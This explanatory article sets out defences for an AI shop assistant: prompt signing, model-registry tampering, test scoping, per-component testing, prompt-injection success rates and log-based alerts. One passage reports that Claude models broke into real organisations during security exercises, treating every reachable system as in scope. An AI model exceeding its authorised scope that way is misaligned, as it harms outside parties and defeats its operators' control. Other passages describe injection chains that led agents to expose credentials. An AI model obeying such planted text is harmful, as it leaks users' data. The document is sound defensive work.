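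Some setup tools give an agent more access than it needs. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an AWS toolkit for deploying agents on Bedrock AgentCore. By default, the toolkit creates roles with broad rights across the whole AWS account instead of rights to particular resources.

Parizer and Peleg, of the security company Varonis, advise separating the role that runs an application from the role that deploys it. The shop's assistant would have permission to call the model and apply the guardrail, but only the release system could change them. A prompt injection or a flaw in the search page might then let an attacker misuse the assistant's tools, but not use its credentials to rewrite the guardrail.

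The same separation should apply to logs. Shparaga notes that someone with permission to delete the stored logs of model calls can erase the evidence of a jailbreak.

### Red teams in model registries and training platforms

Companies that train or adapt their own models keep them in a *model registry*, a catalogue of versions ready for use. The model files, which contain the weights, are usually in separate storage. IBM's red team, X-Force Red, has targeted such systems for clients. *Becoming the trainer* describes seven scenarios that Hawkins and his colleagues have carried out in these engagements.

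In one chain, testers take over a data scientist's workstation and find credentials for a training platform. A notebook on that platform (a document that mixes code and notes) contains the unencrypted password for a registry, which lets them download the company's models. Keeping passwords out of notebooks would break the chain at that point.

On Amazon's SageMaker platform, the difference between stealing a model and replacing it comes down to one permission.

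| Aim | Access to SageMaker | Access to file storage |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a model | Read only | Read only |
| Replace a model's files | Read only | Read and write |

An intruder who can overwrite a model's files in storage can replace the model without permission to edit the registry, because the registry only points to those files. A company that restricts its registry but lets every data scientist write to the storage is still exposed to this attack.

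Hawkins calls this "model poisoning", but his team put a program in the model file. Some file formats can run code when an application loads them, and the replacement file gave the testers control of the machine that served the model. That is more access than they needed to change the model's answers. It doesn't show that the team retrained a model to behave differently without anyone noticing, which would be harder to do and to detect. Hawkins also covers machine learning in general, so the clients' models may not have been language models.

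Hawkins and Thompson's earlier research, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Hawkins has since published some. One flags an account that lists the models, downloads one and uploads files within 24 hours. Data scientists sometimes do this for legitimate reasons, so a match is only a reason to investigate further.

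Some intruders may not need stolen credentials. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Silent Sabotage* that they found more than 8,000 exposed *container registries*, which store packaged software. About 70% allowed too much access, for example by letting outsiders upload files. The registries contained 1,453 AI models, but these figures don't show how many of the models an outsider could have replaced.

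Hawkins recommends restricting access to the storage and checking models for tampering. Standards for signing model weights exist, as *Prompt Fencing* (2025) notes, but they don't cover the prompts that an application sends to the model.

### Signing a prompt at release

Suppose the shop moves its prompts and settings out of the application database and into the repository where its developers keep their code. Each edit creates a new version with an author and a date, and a second employee has to approve it. A separate release system then signs the approved version with a private key:

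signature = Sign(private key; application, version, system prompt, model, guardrail rules, tool list)

The database can still hold a copy for the orchestrator to read. Before using it, the orchestrator checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. The HMACs described earlier lack this advantage, because a program that checks an HMAC needs the same secret key that produces it. The signature has to cover every setting that matters, or an intruder could leave the prompt alone and switch the model or add a tool.

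| Intruder's change | Signature check |
|---|---|
| Edits the prompt's row | Fails |
| Copies in the signed prompt of another application | Fails, because the signature covers the application |
| Restores an old signed version | Passes, unless the orchestrator knows which version is current |
| Edits the row and signs it with the stolen key | Passes |
| Edits only a retrieved document | Passes |

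Suppose the intruder edits the prompt's database row, changing "Never promise a refund above £200" to "£2,000". The text no longer matches the signature, so the orchestrator rejects it and raises an alert. If the orchestrator then shuts down, anyone who can change one character in the database can take the assistant offline, but if it continues without a system prompt, the intruder has removed every rule. The shop can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of the current signed prompt in the application's files for the orchestrator to use instead. The orchestrator should also get the current version number from those files, because an intruder who can write to the database could otherwise restore an old prompt with weaker rules.

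An intruder who steals the signing key can sign the £2,000 version, and every customer's conversation will then run under the new rule. The check passes because a signature shows only that somebody used the key. The shop can make theft harder by keeping the key in a service that signs approved versions without revealing it, but an intruder who can submit requests to that service may not need to steal the key. If the shop also required the reviewer's signature, made with a different key, stealing one key would no longer be enough. The shop can detect the change by comparing the live prompt with the repository, where it won't match any reviewed version. It can then withdraw the stolen key and sign the last good version with a new one.

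None of this protects an orchestrator whose code the intruder can change, since the intruder could delete the check. A signature also cannot correct a bad prompt that the reviewers approved.

Published designs for detecting altered prompts are at an early stage. *A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching an integrity hash to each prompt, so that an application can reject altered prompts and log the request. Its example puts the hash on the user's message and leaves the system prompt without one. A plain hash wouldn't protect a stored prompt, because an intruder who edits the text can compute a new hash.

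In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose a design in which the agent signs each prompt. Any prompt derived from it carries the original's signature and can only add restrictions. If a check fails, the system denies the operation. They report detecting every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead, but have postponed publishing the full evaluation. They built the system on the platform of MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works. They assume that an attacker can't compromise the registry that identifies agents. For a stored system prompt, it would be safer to keep the signing key away from the running agent, so that an intruder who takes over the agent can't sign a new prompt.

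Suppose an intruder leaves the prompt alone and edits a help article to say that customers have 14 days to return a purchase instead of 30. The prompt's signature is still valid, but the assistant gives the wrong deadline to everyone whose question retrieves the article.

The shop can sign its own help articles too. Retrieval systems usually split documents into passages, so the program that splits them has to check the article's signature first and then sign each passage. Signing customers' reviews would help less, because an unaltered review may still contain an instruction the customer planted.

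Rajagopalan and Rao accept that an attacker may control the documents, and they limit what the agent can do after reading them. In the shop, the refund tool's rules do this, so a false sentence in an article can't raise the refund limit. Those rules can't stop the assistant from giving the wrong return deadline, because it does that in an ordinary reply without a tool call.

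## Testing and monitoring the whole chain

A shop that signs its prompts and enforces its refund limit in code may still have one database account with too many rights. A test of the whole application should reveal that. But testers who can reach customers' records and the live system prompt can do damage, so the shop has to set limits on the test before it starts.

### What the testers may touch

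The written authorisation should name every system in scope: the chat page, the API, the database, the store that holds the model settings, and any cloud service they use. It should also give the test dates, the accounts the testers will use and the name of the person who can stop the test. If it leaves a system out, the two sides may later disagree about it, as happened with CodeWall and Lilli.

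Written limits are not enough when the tester is an AI agent. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations during security exercises, because they treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise. According to the security company Sophos, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A firewall that allowed connections only to the agreed addresses would have kept the models from reaching those organisations.

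The shop should also create test customers with invented orders. If Ben and Chloe are test accounts and Ben's session returns Chloe's order, the testers have proved a flaw without reading a real person's data. Each order's delivery note can contain a random code. If that code appears in a reply, the application must have read the order, because a model couldn't have produced the code by chance. gfuzzer's account of the AWS files lacks this kind of proof.

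Mandiant and Quarkslab both tested applications before release, when testers can delete and edit more freely. The results apply to the live application only if it matches the version tested. OWASP's *AI security testing* therefore says to test with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

If the testers must use the live database, the agreement should limit what they read. They could count the rows in a table and open a single row without keeping a copy.

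To test write access safely, the shop can add an unused prompt to the table that holds the live ones. The testers then try to change one word of it. Success proves that their account can write to that table, but not that the orchestrator would load an edited prompt. To test whether it would, they can edit a prompt in a separate copy of the application, adding an instruction to end every reply with a harmless phrase, and see whether the phrase appears.

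### Configuration first or prompts first

SRLabs first checks what is exposed and how it is configured, then identities and privileges, then the rest of the application, and finally the model. It says an attacker meets the parts in this order. The engagement with the exposed debug page ended at the second step. SRLabs cautions that this is "one case, not a population", and it has not yet published a study of how common such paths are.

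Many assessments start with prompts. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists prompt injection first and infrastructure later, although testers don't have to follow that order. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker who had attacked several agents said that discussion of LLM security had focused on prompt injection and harmful content, but that the real damage typically happened in the connections between a system's parts.

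Testers who concentrate on prompts can miss flaws in ordinary software. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes one that processed videos with an outdated version of the program FFmpeg. A specially made video file could make the server send requests to internal addresses, a flaw that no test of the model's replies would have found. Microsoft's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

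Testers who get a model to misbehave can also fail to notice that they should not have had access to it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the most common failure the company's red team found was missing access control on the agent. Several agents held one employee's credentials but accepted messages from anyone authorised on the internal network.

Testers who check only the configuration miss attacks that depend on a sequence of steps. In one Microsoft operation, the team used prompt injections in less widely used languages to discover the application's internal functions. A planted instruction then made the model write a script that called those functions, and running the script extracted private user data. Each step depended on the one before, and a list of open ports and account rights would not have revealed the sequence. When a network rule stopped NVIDIA's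 testers from sending credentials out directly, they led agents through a series of apparent errors until the agents displayed the credentials in the chat, which the rule didn't cover.

SRLabs' order is the better starting point because an open debug page takes minutes to find and can expose everything behind it. But testers should keep going after they find the first serious flaw. In SRLabs' published case, the testers never needed the last two steps, so the owner didn't learn whether the assistant's tools would have resisted an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest choosing a harmful outcome first and working backwards. For the shop, the outcome could be that one customer reads another's order, and the testers would try every route to it, with and without the model.

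### Testing each link separately

An attack on the whole application ends at the first control that stops it, so the later controls go untested. To test them, the shop can give the testers whatever an attacker would have gained by getting past the earlier ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say developers must assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. Testers can reproduce this by replacing the model with a small program that sends any tool call they choose. The program never refuses, so any refusal must come from the orchestrator, the tool or the database. OWASP likewise recommends bypassing the model and sending tool calls to the component that checks them.

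Here is how this could work for the shop's assistant, with the testers logged in as Ben.

| Link | What the testers start with | What they try | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to server | Full control of Ben's browser | Send a forged earlier reply, then Chloe's session identifier | The forged reply never reaches the model, and the server rejects the session |
| Guardrails and model | The chat window and a product review | Many direct and planted injections | The success rate stays below a limit set in advance |
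| Orchestrator | A program in place of the model | Request Chloe's order | The orchestrator refuses before any query runs |
| Database | The assistant's account, in a session for Ben | Request all orders, then change the session's customer number and repeat | Neither query returns anyone else's orders |
| Document search | Direct access to the search index as Ben | Search for a procedure meant for staff | The search returns none of it |
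| Refund tool | A valid token for Ben | Request more than he paid, or payment to a new card | The tool refuses, and no money moves |
| Write access to settings | The assistant's database account | Edit the unused prompt | The database refuses |
| Signature check | An unsigned prompt in the test copy | Start a new chat | The orchestrator uses the last signed prompt and raises an alert |

The testers should also check that Ben can see his own order. A database that returned nothing to anyone would pass the database test but be useless.

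Document search needs its own test because copied documents can lose their access rules. NVIDIA reported in October 2025 that it commonly saw this when the copying program had a token that could read everything, or when permission changes were slow to reach the copy. Testers should remove an employee's access to a document, then search for it again as that employee. OWASP counts an unauthorised result as a failure even if the model declines to use it, because the data has already left the place where the access rules applied.

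Suppose the orchestrator forwards the request for Chloe's order, but row-level security blocks the query. An attack through the chat would fail, and the shop might conclude that both controls work. Testing each control separately would show that the shop is relying on the database alone.

An application can pass every separate test and still expose other customers' data. For example, the testers might open a database session for Ben by hand and get only his orders, while the live orchestrator uses an account that can read everyone's. So they should finish by sending the same requests through the complete application, still with the program in place of the model.

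### Repeated trials

The guardrail test is the only one in the table that depends on a model's output, so a single result means little. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, a US government centre at NIST, planted instructions in simulated workplaces for an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

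If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some combinations of attack and task must therefore have failed nearly every time. Changing the attack helped more than repeating it. In a separate test, attacks developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest standard attack.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives benchmark results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

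These rates don't carry over from one application to another, even with the same model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that operated a graphical interface, the attack's success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract secrets from an assistant running Opus 4.6, and none succeeded.

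Even 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a later success. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit for the true success rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.05% for 6,000 attempts. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that later attackers use similar methods, and Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The formula would have given a limit of 2.3% after Quarkslab's first 129 failures, but El Yadini and his colleagues then succeeded with a new method.

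An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the control, such as a database timeout or a model that doesn't understand the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that small models often can't read encoded instructions that larger ones can, so an organization that switches to a larger model could unknowingly lose this protection. Testers should find out which component stopped each attack and repeat the tests after every change of model.

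OWASP asks testers to report success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and to count untested areas as findings. For the shop's guardrails, the report should give the number of attempts, the number of distinct methods, and whether each attempt started in a fresh session.

### Joining the logs

To reconstruct an attack, an investigator has to match a chat message with the actions that followed. The easiest way is for the server to give each incoming message a request identifier, which every component records. Suppose message 7102 leaves these entries.

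| Source | Entry for request 7102 |
|---|---|
| API | Customer 5 (Ben), 14:02 |
| Settings | System prompt version 12, guardrail version 4 |
| Conversation | "Where is order 4417?" |
| Orchestrator | Tool call to look up order 4417 |
| Database | One row returned, belonging to customer 6 |

Each entry looks harmless on its own. Together, they show that Ben received Chloe's order.

Official guidance recommends much of this. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, advises recording an agent's inputs, outputs, intermediate steps, data access, tool use and identity, according to a copy at Prompt Risk DB. CSC, an Isle of Man government body, also recommends recording the system prompt version, the documents retrieved, the amount of data each tool returned, and an identifier that links the log entries.

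The orchestrator has to keep part of this record because, as SRLabs notes, a network monitor shows what crossed a boundary, but not which tool the model called or with what arguments. Companies can also miss whole applications. Datadog found some of its own applications bypassing the gateway that should have handled their requests to model providers.

A request identifier doesn't connect separate requests. In SRLabs' case, one request produced the password, later ones used it, and none went through the model. Investigators have to link such steps by the account, the network address and the time. The log should identify each token without containing it. To help trace planted text, the log should also record which review the assistant retrieved and who wrote that review, perhaps weeks earlier.

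### Which patterns should raise an alert

Daniels and Muneer advise sending application and infrastructure logs to one central monitoring system. The shop could start with these alerts.

| Pattern | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A customer receives a row that belongs to someone else | A missing access check | A shared household order |
| The assistant's database account runs a query with no matching tool call | SQL injection or stolen credentials | Maintenance |
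| The live prompt differs from the approved version | Edited settings | An unfinished release |
| Someone reads an invented order outside a test | A search through other people's data | A backup |
| Many refusals, then an unusually long reply | A successful jailbreak | A customer who rephrased a question |
| The assistant contacts a new network address | A forged request | A new delivery company |

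The first four are exact comparisons, while the last two need thresholds and will produce more false alarms. The second can detect an attacker who reaches the database without using the chat, but only if the monitoring system checks each identifier against a recorded tool call, because an attacker could invent an identifier.

An alert may also come too late, as when the assistant sends a refund in two seconds and an employee reads the alert an hour later. For serious alerts, the monitoring system could switch off the refund tool until somebody investigates. The testers should record which of their attacks raised an alert and how long the shop took to respond. They should also try to delete the evidence of their attacks, since OWASP recommends checking that an agent under attack can't alter its own logs.

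### How much conversation to keep

A log that links every customer's identity to everything they typed is itself a valuable target, like the stored conversations on Lilli and in SRLabs' case.

CSC suggests storing a redacted prompt, or a hash of it alongside the time, user and model, when the full text is too sensitive. A hash lets an investigator check whether a user sent a particular known message, but it can't reveal the wording of a new attack. It also gives little privacy to predictable messages, because someone who steals the log can hash "Where is order 4417?" for every order number and look for matches. Redacted text is more useful, although the redaction program may miss some personal details.

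The six alerts use identities, row owners, tool calls, settings versions, network addresses, refusal counts and reply lengths, so none of them needs the text of the conversation. The shop could keep this data for a year and the full text for 30 days, with the text encrypted and readable only with a second employee's approval. If an alert fires, the shop could keep that conversation until the investigation ends. But if the shop discovers an attack after two months, the text might be gone, and the shop would know which orders the attacker read but perhaps not how the attacker misled the model.
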